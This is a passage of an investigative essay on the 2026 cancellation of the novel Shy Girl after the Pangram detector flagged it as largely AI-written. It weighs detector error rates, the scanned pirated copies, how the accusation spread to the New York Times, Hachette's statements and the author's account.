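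That decimal point suggests more precision than the method has. Emi and colleagues put the detector's resolution at about 75 words, so it cannot separate human and AI writing sentence by sentence. DeBoer appended 71 words by ChatGPT to 239 words from a 2017 essay. The combined text was 23 percent AI by word count, but Pangram classified all of it as AI-generated with high confidence. The added text was slightly too short for the detector to separate from the rest, which explains why Pangram missed the boundary but does not justify its high confidence.

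In DeBoer's other, more troubling example, Pangram classified a section of about 300 words as entirely AI-generated when someone submitted it alone, but as entirely human when it was part of the full 5,000-word essay. DeBoer says no AI was involved in either. The surrounding text can therefore change how Pangram classifies a passage. In a book that Pangram mostly classifies as AI, some human passages could be labeled AI because of the text around them, and AI passages surrounded by human text could be labeled human.

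Emi and colleagues also count text as "AI-generated" if a person wrote it and a language model then rewrote it so heavily that the model became its main author. An editor who put Ballard's whole manuscript through a chatbot could therefore have produced the 78 percent. Stoffel (2026), in *Confessions of an award-winning AI memoirist*, reports a score of 82 percent for an article in which, by his account, he used AI only to correct the punctuation and to argue about structure. Readers can't check his account from the article, but the label's breadth leaves room for such disputes. Pangram's guide to its scores makes the distinction less clear by describing the percentage as the share of AI-generated or AI-assisted writing.

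Some of the other 22 percent may be AI-assisted text or AI text that the detector missed, so the finding doesn't show that a person wrote it. Pangram (2026) lists better detection of AI-generated writing in texts of more than 2,000 words among the improvements in version 3.3, which came out in May. Earlier versions presumably missed some AI writing in texts of that length.

### The two scans and the copies behind them

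Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, posted the first scan on X on January 22 or 23, 2026, with a link to the full report. Pangram ran the second for Thad McIlroy, a publishing consultant who later took the story to the New York Times. McIlroy (2026) writes in *I Had the Literary Scoop of the Year* that shops refused to sell him the British ebook because of territorial restrictions, so he asked a friend in Austria to find a copy without copy protection. He converted the file to a Word document, removed the bonus material and sent it to Pangram. The company replied overnight that 78.4 percent of the text was AI-generated.

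The blogger Audrey Hinson, who has defended Ballard, found a web address repeated in the text of the report that Spero had posted. It belonged to OceanofPDF, a site that distributes pirated books. Hinson concluded that Pangram had scanned a pirated copy, which is by far the most likely explanation. The address does not show which edition the pirates copied.

Hinson also wrote to McIlroy. By her account, he replied that the first file from his friend would not open, that a second came from a different source, and that he did not know for certain whether this one was the self-published or the UK edition. That is hard to reconcile with his essay, which describes removing a bonus section and a short story that only the UK edition had. He also told Hinson that his friend said the file had been bought. Hinson doubts this, arguing that ebooks without copy protection are nearly always pirated. Some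 shops do sell such ebooks legally, however.

The choice of edition probably has little effect on the score. McIlroy later compared the two editions and, much like Chandler Klang Smith, found copy edits and added material. Pangram should give nearly the same result for nearly the same words, so the second scan confirms that the first result was not a fluke of one file, but not that Pangram was right.

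McIlroy then tried two other detectors, Originality and GPTZero, which he says reached the same conclusion, though he gives no figures for either. He considers such reports a reason to ask an author or publisher questions, not proof of guilt, and warns that three detectors can all be wrong.

James Taranto, an editor at the Wall Street Journal, wrote about Hinson's discovery in an April column in which he called the AI detector a "defamation machine". He suggested that Ballard might be able to sue her accusers, including over the unauthorized copy. Whether Pangram had a right to the file is a fair question, but it doesn't affect whether the classification was correct, because a pirated novel normally has the same words as a legal one.

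Taranto's other criticism does bear on the 78 percent finding. Requarth (2026) reports in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* that Taranto ran three of the Journal's opinion pieces through Pangram after a study using the same detector had flagged them. All three results had changed. One piece went from "mixed" to entirely human, another from "mixed" to entirely AI-generated, and the third from AI-generated to 44 percent. Taranto thought this was enough to discredit any accusation based on Pangram. Pangram had revised both its model and its categories, which may explain much of the change, but that would do little to reassure someone whose reputation depends on the result.

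Hinson reports no reply from Pangram about the pirated copy. Spero has defended the detector more generally, arguing that it picks up "signals much deeper than surface-level style". After a public argument with him, Requarth consulted independent computer scientists and wrote in a correction on April 17 that Pangram was quite accurate on text written entirely by a major language model, even when it was short. Requarth still distrusts companies' error rates when people apply them to messier, real-world writing, and notes that Pangram, in its technical report, discourages using the detector as the only evidence of plagiarism.

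### Whether file conversion could explain the score

Hinson points out that pirated files are often scanned and converted between formats, which can alter the text. Emi and colleagues recommend Word files or plain text over PDFs because extracting text from a PDF can introduce errors. They also advise users to remove headers and footers, and the repeated web address resembles one.

The best evidence on how much conversion affects Pangram's results is the blog post *Scanning for Pangram errors*, by someone who runs an online community for romance readers. The blogger bought 45 old books and magazines that had no digital edition, scanned the pages and converted the images to text with AI software. Pangram divided the resulting 2,883,616 words into 8,029 segments and classified one as AI-generated and three as AI-assisted. All four came from tables that the conversion software had invented,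 including one in Chinese on a page that was blank in print.

So conversion can put AI-generated text into a human book, but here it affected only about 0.05 percent of the segments. To explain the result for *Shy Girl*, conversion would have had to invent or rewrite tens of thousands of words, and readers would have noticed that the flagged passages were missing from their paperbacks. A web address on every page adds only a few words to each. Pangram also ignores line spacing, so the misplaced page breaks in the self-published edition should not have affected the score much.

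The second scan is further evidence against this explanation, if McIlroy really had a different file. Separate conversions of two files would be unlikely to damage the text in ways that produced almost the same percentage. The address probably doesn't explain the 78 percent, though it is a good reason to repeat the scan with a clean copy.

### Error rates on fiction

The two most useful independent tests used different kinds of fiction. In a University of Chicago working paper, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including 1,000 excerpts from novels that averaged 967 words. Four language models each wrote a counterpart to every passage.

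In 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested 495 human passages of about 500 words each, by 99 authors, all published before ChatGPT's release. A third of the passages were fiction. Three newer models wrote some passages from a simple prompt, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog, and others imitating a particular author after seeing five samples of that author's work.

| Detector | Human novels flagged (Chicago) | Human fiction flagged (Epoch) | Simple AI fiction missed (Epoch) | Imitative AI fiction missed (Epoch) |
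|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| GPTZero | 0.45% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Originality | 0.25% | 10% | 1% | 5% |

Pangram did very well in both tests and missed none of the AI-generated novel excerpts in the Chicago study. Originality wrongly flagged 16 of Epoch's 165 human fiction passages as AI-generated, so its matching result for *Shy Girl* adds less evidence than GPTZero's.

A result of zero does not mean that the true error rate is zero. If a detector wrongly flags a share *p* of human passages, and its errors are independent, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* passages is

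(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5 percent gives a reasonable upper limit for *p*, about 0.3 percent for the 1,000 novel excerpts and 1.8 percent for the 165 fiction passages.

The choice of texts is a bigger limitation. The Chicago novels came from Project Gutenberg, which mostly carries old books whose copyright has expired. Some of the excerpts had no periods, which raised the average reading difficulty of the human novels to grade 45, compared with 8 to 10 for the AI versions. A detector could separate those without picking up subtle signals. Jabarian and Imas also chose each detector's cutoff to suit the test texts, although Pangram still flagged no human passage at an ordinary fixed cutoff of 0.5. Epoch's fiction came from established short-story writers, whose prose is unlikely to resemble an unedited horror novel.

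*Scanning for Pangram errors* reports a closer comparison, using "a large number" of stories from Royal Road, a website for amateur serial fiction. The detector found no AI in any story from before ChatGPT's release. This is probably the most relevant result for a self-published novelist, but the post does not give the number of stories, and Pangram may have trained on some of them.

Emi and colleagues report that Pangram's own tests found no false positives in 10,495 pieces of long creative writing. Poetry had the highest false positive rate of any category, at 3.5 percent. It would be useful to know where prose as lyrical as that of *Shy Girl* falls between those two rates.

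Pangram advertises a false positive rate of one in 10,000, meaning it claims to flag one in every 10,000 human passages. The post about scanned books also makes the common mistake of treating this rate as the chance that a flagged passage is human. If the detector scanned 10,000 human passages and one AI passage, it would flag about two, and one of those would be human.

### Frankenstein, the Bible and non-native writers

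Days after Hachette canceled *Shy Girl*, people on X were posting examples of detectors mistaking famous texts for AI writing. Zeale (2026) reported one screenshot in which a detector labeled the opening of a chapter of *Frankenstein* 100 percent AI-generated, and another in which a detector attributed the Gettysburg Address to AI. The blog post *Mary Shelley Was a Fraud* names GPTZero, Copyleaks and Scribbr among the tools that flagged Shelley's novel.

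Pangram acknowledges that older detectors make this mistake with *Frankenstein*, the Declaration of Independence and the Bible, and has a convincing explanation. Those detectors measure perplexity, which is low when a language model would have predicted most of the words. For a passage of *n* words to which the model assigns probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Perplexity would be 100 if every word had a probability of 1 percent, and 2 if every word had a probability of 50 percent. The Bible and *Frankenstein* appear so often in training data that language models can predict many of their words. Their perplexity is therefore low, and a detector that relies on perplexity misclassifies such familiar texts as AI-generated.

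*Shy Girl* was too new and too obscure for that to happen. But a novel full of stock phrases is also predictable, so a perplexity detector might flag it even if a person wrote every word. This may weaken GPTZero's result, since Epoch says GPTZero relies on perplexity and on how much it varies through a text. Pangram does not use perplexity, and its score of zero on the Chicago novels is good evidence that it does not mistake old books for AI writing in the same way.

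The complaint about bias also began with older software. Fortune (2023) reported that a Stanford study from that April had found detectors strongly biased against non-native English speakers. Emi and colleagues report that Pangram 3.1 wrongly flagged none of the 91 texts by non-native writers from what appears to be the same study. But those texts had been public for years, and they also warn that developers can easily train a detector on a published test.

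In a newer and larger test of 25,996 student essays, many by students still learning English, Pangram reported no false positives in any group. As Emily argues in *Pangram is not an oracle* (2026), a perfect score should make people suspicious, because it often means some of the test texts were in the training data. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) describes another blogger's test of 150 articles that the *Pan African Review* published before 2024. Pangram flagged none of them, which is evidence against the claim that it penalizes the formal English of many African writers.

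The commercial detector therefore appears to have largely overcome the bias that the Stanford study found, although much of the evidence comes from the company. One result suggests otherwise. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports false positive rates of 4.5 percent on English-only web pages and 28.5 percent on bilingual ones for an open version of Pangram. The method overstates both rates because it counts any machine-written text in the comparison pages as an error. The open version is also not the product that scanned *Shy Girl*. Even so, both rates were well above the 1 percent that the study's cutoff corresponded to on benchmark human text.

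Hinson, who notes that Ballard is Black, also cites research showing that language models are biased against African American English. This bias is a serious problem in software used to judge people, but it is different from mistaking their writing for a chatbot's. Hinson does not claim that Ballard's prose has features of African American English.

### Why a whole book is not thousands of separate tests

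At the average segment length in the scanned books, a 65,000-word novel has about 181 segments, so a score of 78 percent means about 141 were flagged. If Pangram wrongly flagged 1 percent of human segments at random, it would flag about two in a human-written novel of that length and almost never reach 141, so the score can look like overwhelming proof.

The calculation fails if the errors are not independent. The segments of a human-written novel share an author and usually a style. If Pangram mistakes that style for a chatbot's in chapter one, it will probably do so again in chapter ten. Averaging over a whole novel removes random errors, but not errors caused by the author's style.

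Requarth quotes a calculation by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that has the same difficulty. If a student submits 500 to 1,000 pieces of work over four years, and one piece in every 10,000 is a false positive, between 5 and 10 percent of students would be falsely accused before they graduated. This assumes that the errors fall on students at random. DeBoer suspects that they fall on students who write in a style near the boundary. In that case, fewer students would be accused, but some would be accused repeatedly.

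Epoch acknowledges that its human passages are not fully independent, because it used five by each author. The 165 fiction passages came from 33 people. If a detector tends to get all five of an author's passages right or all five wrong, the test effectively has closer to 33 results than 165, and the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1.8 percent to 8.7 percent.

Neither test measured how often Pangram would classify most of a human-written horror novel as AI-generated, which is the error rate that matters for Ballard. Nobody has published that rate, but the chance that a flagged novel is AI-generated depends heavily on it. If the rate were 1 percent and Pangram correctly flagged 95 percent of AI-generated horror novels, then by the odds formula, with a base rate of 10 percent, a flagged novel would have about a 91 percent chance of being AI-generated. If the rate were 5 percent, the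 chance would be about 68 percent. These error rates are invented for illustration.

### The detector and the readers

Readers had accused *Shy Girl* of being written by AI before Pangram scanned it. The scan would be independent confirmation if the detector and the readers made their mistakes for unrelated reasons.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 horror novels written without AI, readers wrongly suspect 100 and a detector wrongly flags ten. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, about one novel will be in both groups. But if the same florid style misleads both readers and the detector, all ten flagged novels could be among the 100 that readers suspect. An innocent author would then be ten times as likely to face both accusations, and the second accusation would add much less evidence to the first.

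This problem is worse for *Shy Girl* because Spero posted his scan after readers had complained that the book sounded like a chatbot, whereas the published error rates come from ordinary human writing. A detector's false positives are likely to be concentrated among human-written books that sound like a chatbot.

It is uncertain how much the detector's signals overlap with the signs that readers cite. Pangram says that a recognizable habit, such as using em dashes, is only one of hundreds of thousands of signals its detector uses. DeBoer's experiments give this some support. In about 15 minutes, deBoer wrote a paragraph of roughly 100 words that deliberately avoided well-known signs such as "It's not X, it's Y", and Pangram classified it as entirely AI-generated with high confidence. The detector must have responded to something other than the signs on a typical reader's list. But a person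 wrote the paragraph, so people can also produce whatever the detector responded to, and deBoer thinks some people write that way naturally.

As Foster pointed out, agreement between detectors has the same weakness. It is probably smaller for GPTZero, whose method differs most from Pangram's. The judgments of the detectors and the readers would be stronger evidence if the same readers, without knowing the dates, picked out a set of overwrought horror novels from before ChatGPT as AI-generated, and Pangram and GPTZero both classified those novels as human-written.

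## How the suspicion spread from readers to the New York Times

The New York Times made the 78 percent figure famous in March 2026, nearly eight months after a reader first suggested on Goodreads that AI had written *Shy Girl*. In between, people on Reddit, YouTube and X spread the suspicion, as did a publishing consultant. Some added evidence, while others mostly gave the suspicion a larger audience.

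### Goodreads and Reddit

On July 13, 2025, a Goodreads reviewer who at first took the book for a draft called it overwritten and repetitive, but did not mention AI. Eleven days later, another reviewer was "pretty sure this was AI generated" but gave no reasons. This is the earliest dated accusation among the prominent reviews.

Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) reports that readers had been "raising alarms" for months about the prose and the lack of depth. Many of the early complaints were only about quality, so counting them as warnings about AI makes the accusation look older and more widespread than it was.

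By January 10, 2026, the suspicion was common enough that an admirer with an advance copy argued against it in a five-star review. The Reddit post by the self-described book editor probably dates from the same month, as several accounts say, although Wall puts it in the middle of 2025. The Daily Dot quotes the poster asking how "the publishers" would handle an obvious AI novel, a question that makes sense only if a publisher had already bought the book. McIlroy, the consultant who took the story to the Times, writes that The Bookseller, a British trade magazine, covered Hachette's acquisition in June 2025, so the post is unlikely to be older than that.

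McIlroy says that in early February 2026 he received a link to a "year-old Reddit thread". A thread that old would date from about the time Ballard self-published the novel, so it can hardly be the one containing the poster's question. McIlroy may have seen a different thread or misjudged its age.

He also writes that the first accusations appeared five or six months before Hachette announced the book. The American announcement was on July 30, so that would mean February 2025, which is barely possible. SHuSH changes this to about six months before Hachette acquired the novel. That is almost certainly wrong, because the novel was not yet on sale six months before June 2025.

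The Daily Dot credits the self-described editor on Reddit with raising the allegation first, but the July review on Goodreads is earlier if the Reddit post dates from January. Foster says the poster was one commenter in a thread of more than 300 comments, where users were already asking whether ChatGPT had written the book. If so, someone else on Reddit had raised the question earlier. The poster contributed a list of specific writing habits that other readers could look for.

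Landymore's Futurism article, *Novel Pulled From Shelves After Author Is Accused of Using AI*, reports that some commenters also accused Ballard of using AI to answer a written interview. If they meant the Bookstr interview and were right, her remarks there about liking lyrical prose would be weaker evidence of her own taste.

Few people could check the criticism against the original book. According to litlaughluv's *A Major Book Release Was Scrapped Due to AI Accusations*, the self-published edition disappeared from Amazon before Hachette announced its own, and secondhand copies sold at inflated prices. McIlroy could not find a copy for sale in February and eventually borrowed one through a library.

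### The frankie's shelf video

The video "i'm pretty sure this book is ai slop" runs for two hours, 40 minutes and 33 seconds. McIlroy dates it to January 19, 2026, The Drey Dossier to January 18, and SHuSH to January 29.

The last date is wrong. The editor who accused the book on Goodreads added a note about the video to a review dated January 22. Festivaltopia (2026), an entertainment site, also described the video in an article dated January 28. The article is generally a poor source on the affair, but it could not have described the video before it existed. The date in SHuSH is probably a misprint for January 19, and a time zone difference could explain the other disagreement.

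Most of the video's audience found it before the Times published anything.

| Date in 2026 | Views | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 28 | Hundreds of thousands | Festivaltopia |
| Before March 19 | Over 1 million | McIlroy |
| About March 20 | Over 1.2 million | Landymore |
| Late March | 1,369,677 | SHuSH |
| April | More than 1.5 million | The Post |

In late March the video had about 280 views for every Goodreads rating of *Shy Girl*. Even allowing for repeat views and for readers who never rate books, most viewers had probably not read the novel and knew its prose from the passages the host had chosen.

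Foster writes that over a million people watched nearly three hours of analysis, but a view count doesn't show how much of a video people watched. The Goodreads editor advised people in a hurry to skip to the last 20 or 30 minutes, where they would have heard the conclusion without most of the evidence.

The host contributed the line-by-line catalogue of wording that Smith admired in *Dog Eat Dog*. It gave viewers far more of the text to judge than the Reddit post had, even if the selection was one-sided. Other videos followed or were already circulating, and by January 29 the novelist whose endorsement appears on the cover had seen "upwards of ten" about possible signs of AI in the book.

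Goodreads restricted reviews of the novel around this time. Festivaltopia dates the restriction to mid-January, but Goodreads has reviews dated January 21 and 22, so the restriction more likely began later. In a January 29 note, the cover endorser said that reviewers could edit their reviews again.

### From Spero's post to the Times

Spero, Pangram's chief executive, posted his scan on X within days of the video. According to the Times, he tested the full text after hearing the claims about *Shy Girl*. The scan was the first evidence that did not depend on readers' impressions of the prose.

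Few people saw the post, which had 2,125 views and 17 likes according to The Drey Dossier, the newsletter of Ballard's defender Audrey Hinson. Hinson slightly exaggerates when she concludes that "nothing happened" as a result, because Festivaltopia mentioned a Pangram result within a week.

Requarth's essay, which appears to be the one reposted as seeknomore's *Growing AI Scandal With Careers At Stake* (2026), describes a pattern in which a crowd suspects something, Pangram confirms it and inflames the crowd, and then the company sells the remedy. After the cancellation, Spero urged publishers on LinkedIn to adopt strict AI policies. The commercial motive is plain, but a post with 2,125 views can't have inflamed many people, and the video already had a huge audience. Pangram's influence came mostly through McIlroy and the Times.

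McIlroy gives his version in a blog post from late March 2026. In early February he was discussing publishing with an account executive Pangram had recently hired, and the allegations on social media came up. The executive sent him the Reddit link. McIlroy asked Jane Friedman, who writes a newsletter about the book business, whether she knew of the story. She had noticed it only in passing but thought it worth telling.

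He then obtained the copy that Pangram scanned for him. He considered offering the story to Publishers Weekly, where he is a contributing editor, but says the magazine no longer runs substantial investigations. Instead, he went to a former editor of his who had moved to the New York Times Book Review. The editor told him that an industry consultant could not write the piece, and assigned it to Alexandra Alter, who covers publishing for the paper.

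Alter, the Times reporter, first emailed McIlroy on February 6, less than a week after the sales employee's remark. Over the next five weeks they exchanged emails and spoke several times by phone. McIlroy told her what he had learned about Ballard, the detector results, how old the accusations were, and the differences between the editions. He pressed the Times to hurry because he feared that it would lose interest or that the American edition would come out first.

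McIlroy did not contact Ballard. He says he could find no website, agent or contact details for her, and that going through Hachette would have meant either revealing the story or misleading the publisher about why he wanted to reach her.

### Hinson's criticism and McIlroy's side

Hinson mainly objects that a salesperson for the detector started the process that made its result famous. McIlroy had also known Spero for a couple of years, and by Hinson's account, McIlroy's consulting firm works with publishers and with technology companies that sell to them. She calls the sequence a "pipeline" but says she is not claiming that anyone planned it.

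McIlroy doesn't dispute the sequence. He names the employee's company himself and says that knowing Spero was one reason he trusted the scan. The tip could have come up casually, as he describes, and still have served Pangram's interests. Readers of the Times would have wanted to know about these connections, though they don't make the scan inaccurate. According to SHuSH, which is written by a friend of McIlroy's, the longer Times article quotes him as an expert without saying that he brought the story to the paper, so its readers couldn't trace the tip to Pangram.

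Hinson also objects that McIlroy had five weeks while Ballard had only a day. Ballard told Hinson that the Times first contacted her on March 19, the day the story ran. In his blog post, McIlroy asks why Alter did not insist on access to Ballard first, and he accuses Hachette of abandoning Ballard without a chance to defend herself. Hinson finds this criticism hard to accept from someone who chose not to approach Ballard.

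His reasons for waiting are ordinary for a journalist with an exclusive and justify a delay, but they don't justify giving the author only a few hours to answer. With a week's notice, Ballard could have looked for an early draft or messages with the acquaintance who edited the book.

Hinson adds that McIlroy had faced a similar accusation himself. In July 2024 the book distributor Ingram withdrew his book about AI in publishing after its automated filters flagged the text as AI-generated. He said that AI had produced about 1 percent of it. He complained on LinkedIn, an Ingram executive offered to help, and the book was back on sale within days. He then asked publicly whether other authors had enough protection. Hinson writes that McIlroy put Ballard in the same position eight months later, but the gap was about a year and a half. The comparison is fair in one respect, because McIlroy had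 direct access to the company that could reverse the decision and Ballard, as far as anyone has shown, did not.

Her complaint that McIlroy used an AI-generated summary of the frankie's shelf video is weaker. He quotes YouTube's summary, but he also calls the host's argument convincing and does not say he relied only on the summary.

### What the Times checked itself

The Times published two articles on March 19. The shorter one, which SHuSH quotes, reported the cancellation and said the paper had approached Hachette a day earlier "citing evidence that the novel appeared to be A.I.-generated". The Washington Times gives the same interval. Hinson puts the approach and the cancellation on the same day, but the Times is the better source for when it contacted Hachette. Her first article also says Hachette canceled the book after the story appeared, but the story itself reported the cancellation.

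Alter wrote the longer article, and the blog reallyducksoup reprints much of it. The New York Times's own contribution to the textual evidence was a list of patterns. It made the list with the help of AI detectors, and The Week and others then repeated it. The sentence describing this analysis doesn't name the tools or identify the passages.

The article relies on Spero for the 78 percent figure and attributes it to the test he had posted in January, not to the one Pangram ran for McIlroy. Spero told the paper that the book was "largely A.I. generated, or very heavily A.I. assisted". The second description is compatible with Ballard's claim that someone else put her manuscript through AI.

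The Times also reported that Ballard did not appear to have addressed the allegations "on her feeds". This is misleading even if it is literally true, because she had already answered them in a comment under the frankie's shelf video, where she gave her account of the editing. A Goodreads reviewer linked to a copy of that comment on February 7, almost six weeks before the article, and said Ballard had since deleted it.

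In an email to the Times late on March 19, she denied using AI. McIlroy noticed that the original article did not say whether the paper had tried to reach her, so the Times probably added the denial after publication.

The New York Times's most important addition was an answer from Hachette. Readers had been asking the publisher about the book since January, and the cover endorser was still "anxiously awaiting a response" at the end of that month.

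### Who judged the text before hearing the accusation

Agreement among the accusers is strong evidence only if they formed their opinions independently. At least two Goodreads reviewers probably did. One is the reader who suspected AI in July 2025. The other considered AI after noticing the repetition and the bad layout of their paperback. This reviewer complained that they could barely find a bad review of the book, so they had presumably not seen anyone say AI wrote it. Later edits have replaced the review's original date.

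The Goodreads editor may be a third. The editor accused the book of being AI-written in a review posted before the video came out, and mentions looking up Ballard only afterward. But the review is worded so much like the Reddit post that the two may not be separate opinions. The Reddit poster may also have joined a discussion in which others already suspected ChatGPT.

Spero, McIlroy and the Times all heard the accusation before they examined the text. The host of frankie's shelf published after other readers had made it, and the coverage doesn't show whether the host had suspected AI independently.

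Many people had already judged the novel without suspecting AI. The cover endorser read it about a year before the controversy, noticed typos and strange phrasing, and says that AI "never crossed my mind". But the endorser reports no experience with AI, and people who rarely use language models did little better than chance in the article experiment. The lack of suspicion among such readers is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the book.

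There were at least two or three independent accusers, and there may have been more, because Goodreads had 2,261 reviews in late March and shows only 30 at a time. Copies of the page archived before January 2026 could give a better count, because they would show what reviewers wrote before they could have seen the video.

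## What Hachette decided and what Ballard says happened

Hachette dropped *Shy Girl* within about a day of hearing from the New York Times, and it has never said publicly whether it believes a language model wrote the book. Ballard says an acquaintance used AI while editing the self-published edition. That could be true, but if the detector's result is roughly right, the acquaintance did far more than most people would call editing.

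### March 18 and 19

The Times approached Hachette on Wednesday, March 18. The company said on Thursday that it was withdrawing the novel, and by that afternoon the book was gone from Amazon and Hachette's website, according to the first Times report, which SHuSH quotes. Ballard emailed her denial to the paper late that night.

McIlroy writes that Hachette halted publication "soon after" the Times story, but Hachette told Publishers Lunch, where Somers covered the cancellation, that Orbit had "decided to cancel the book" before the article appeared. Hachette's account fits the Times report, which announced the cancellation as news. But it doesn't show whether Orbit decided before or after the Times called, because a decision on either March 17 or the morning of March 19 would have come before the article.

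Hachette discontinued the British edition, which had been on sale since November. litlaughluv took this to mean that production would stop. The A.V. Club wrote that Hachette had "yanked" the novel from British shelves, but Hachette stated only that Wildfire would stop publishing its edition, so it is unclear whether shops had to return their copies.

### Hachette's words and the reporters' words

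*Publisher cancels horror novel's release over AI claims*, a BBC News report by Glynn, contains the fullest statement from Hachette, which is two sentences long. Hachette says it "remains committed to protecting original creative expression and storytelling", and that Orbit "will not publish Shy Girl" and Wildfire "have decided to no longer continue publishing their edition". It does not mention AI in either sentence.

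Most of what else is publicly known about Hachette's position comes from reporters' paraphrases. The first Times report says that Orbit made its decision after a thorough and lengthy review of the text. The New York Times' longer article, *AI Is Writing Fiction* (2026), reports that a spokeswoman said the cancellation followed a lengthy and thorough analysis. Neither article puts the phrase in quotation marks, but McIlroy and SHuSH later did, which makes the Times's wording look like Hachette's own.

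Hachette has not said who reviewed the text, when they started, what they found, or whether they used a detector or asked Ballard for drafts. SHuSH doubts that the review was lengthy, because it seems to have taken place within 24 hours of the Times's approach, although a couple of editors could read the 250-page novel in that time.

Hachette may have begun reviewing the accusations before March 18 and then hurried to finish when the Times called. Readers had been asking Hachette about the book since January, and it had already postponed the American release before the call. But publishers postpone books for many reasons, and Hachette was still selling the British edition.

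The A.V. Club credits the Times for the news that Hachette had concluded that large portions of the book were AI-generated, but in the Times's reporting only Max Spero, the detector company's chief executive, draws that conclusion. In the A.V. Club's own subheading, large portions instead "were passed through an AI". That would fit Ballard's account, since someone can pass a human manuscript through a chatbot. Wall, writing in April, more accurately reports that Hachette had made "no definitive statement on the claims".

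### The "co-author" report

Another claim, that Hachette judged AI to be the novel's probable "co-author", has no traceable source. The word is not in the statement to the BBC, and neither the Times nor Publishers Weekly attributes it, or any similar finding, to the company.

In the closest published remark, Spero said the book was either largely AI-generated or "very heavily A.I. assisted". Someone may have shortened that to "co-author" and mistakenly attributed it to Hachette, but this is a guess. Without a statement in which Hachette used the word, the claim shouldn't count as evidence of what the company found.

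### Reasons to withdraw a book without deciding who wrote it

A publisher that doubts a book can withdraw it without establishing whether AI wrote it, partly because of what its contracts require. The New York Times reports that many publishers' contracts do not explicitly forbid AI but require authors to affirm that their work is "original", which many people in the business now take to exclude AI-generated text. Hachette also requires this assurance.

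Ballard's contract is not public, but a promise of this kind usually concerns the work rather than what the author knew about it. A publisher might therefore argue that she broke it even if everything she says is true. McIlroy reports that Hachette UK contracted with her directly, so she had no agent to argue the point for her on the British deal.

Hachette also asks authors to disclose their use of AI. According to the first Times report, quoted in *What It Means that Hachette Just Canceled an AI Novel*, the question covers AI use "during the writing process". An author who didn't know her editor had used AI would have had nothing to disclose, and one who did know might have thought the question didn't cover editing. It is unknown whether anyone at Hachette asked Ballard before buying the book.

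Copyright is another reason, though Hachette has not publicly cited it. US law does not protect material that a machine generated without sufficient human authorship (SmarterArticles, *Guilty Until Proven Human*, 2026). A publisher pays for the exclusive right to sell a text, and that right is worth less if anyone may copy long stretches of the text. The problem would probably be worse if a model had drafted *Shy Girl* than if it had rewritten a draft by Ballard, because her copyright in the draft would still cover whatever survived of it in the published book.

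Hachette also had its reputation to consider. Rachel Noorda, the publishing researcher, told Publishers Weekly that limits on authors' use of AI tend to reflect "a market position rather than purely an ethical principle", and that Hachette became concerned only after readers and reviewers objected. The company's guidance for authors says that it uses AI for "operational" tasks, such as short marketing texts, but not for "creative" ones, and that the two can be hard to tell apart. Hachette had also recently joined a copyright suit against Google over AI training, so selling a novel that many readers believed a chatbot had written would have been awkward.

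The American edition would probably have earned little, since the British edition had sold 1,800 print copies. Suppose, using invented figures, that Orbit expected to earn $50,000 from it but would lose $500,000 in sales and goodwill if someone later proved that AI had written the book. The expected loss would exceed the expected earnings if the chance of such proof was above 50,000/500,000, or 10 percent. A company in that position would cancel even a book that it thought a person had probably written, so the cancellation is weak evidence of whether Hachette believed the accusation.

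A later case shows that a book can be stopped with little proof that AI wrote it. In July 2026, first-time crime novelist Jerry Falade lost a reported $2.4 million deal with Minotaur, a Macmillan imprint. According to SmarterArticles, his agents withdrew the manuscript because they could no longer substantiate what they had been told about AI use. The OECD's *US Publisher Cancels $2.4 Million Book Deal Over Suspected AI-Generated Content* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says instead that Minotaur canceled the contract, partly over copyright. Falade says the book is his own work, and neither source reports a finding that AI wrote it.

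McIlroy thinks Hachette could have published *Shy Girl* with a clear advisory and let readers judge. That would have addressed the complaint that readers were being misled, but not the doubts about copyright and originality.

### Ballard's account

Ballard first answered the accusation in her comment under the frankie's shelf video. According to The A.V. Club's summary, she said that she wrote the book herself and that an associate then did a lot of editing and formatting, and she suggested that this person might have run it through AI. By March she was telling the Times that the associate had used AI. In an email to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in The Independent's *Horror novel reportedly pulled from publication after suspected use of AI*, she said that she "did not personally use AI" and advised other writers to research editors before trusting them.

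In the winter, Ballard said the acquaintance might have used AI, and by March she said the acquaintance definitely had. She may have questioned the acquaintance in between, or reread the book with the accusation in mind, but none of the published versions of her account explains how she found out or what the acquaintance asked the AI to do. The coverage doesn't include the acquaintance's side of the story.

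The main difficulty is the amount of AI-generated text. If Pangram's figure is about right, it makes up more than three-quarters of the novel, which is more than an editor would normally produce by asking a chatbot to fix the grammar. The acquaintance would have had to let a model rewrite most of the book. Ballard gave this some support when she commented that the acquaintance had changed a lot of the wording.

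Ballard says she published the book without a careful final read, which would explain how she missed such a large change in the self-published edition. But she probably saw the text again before Wildfire published it. In June 2025 the commissioning editor at Wildfire, who had nothing to do with the editing Ballard complains of, told The Bookseller it had been a pleasure "to work with Mia on refining her brilliant novel". This was publicity and may exaggerate how much refining took place, but McIlroy found copy edits when he compared the two editions, and publishers normally send those to the author for approval.

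This is strong evidence that Ballard noticed the new wording, but much weaker evidence that she doubted a person had written it. She says the acquaintance encouraged her to be more poetic, and an author who had asked for help and liked lyrical prose could have gladly accepted the result. She also might not have recognized it as a chatbot's work, since most people do badly in experiments that test this.

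### What each kind of AI use would leave in the text

Light editing, full rewriting and drafting would leave different traces, some of them only in Ballard's files.

| What the model did | Sentences in the book | Plot and details | What Ballard should have on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited lightly | Mostly hers, with fewer misspellings | Hers | A draft with nearly the same wording |
| Rewrote her draft | Mostly the model's | Mostly hers, including her mistakes | A draft with the same scenes in other words |
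| Drafted from her outline | The model's | Hers where the outline was specific | Notes or an outline, but no full draft |

Light editing is the explanation hardest to reconcile with the published book. In the essay experiment described earlier, chatbots added many adjectives even when told to make minimal changes, and several rounds of such edits might add up to something like a rewrite. But a single round of corrections should have left most of the sentences recognizably Ballard's, and Pangram would more likely have labeled them AI-assisted than AI-generated.

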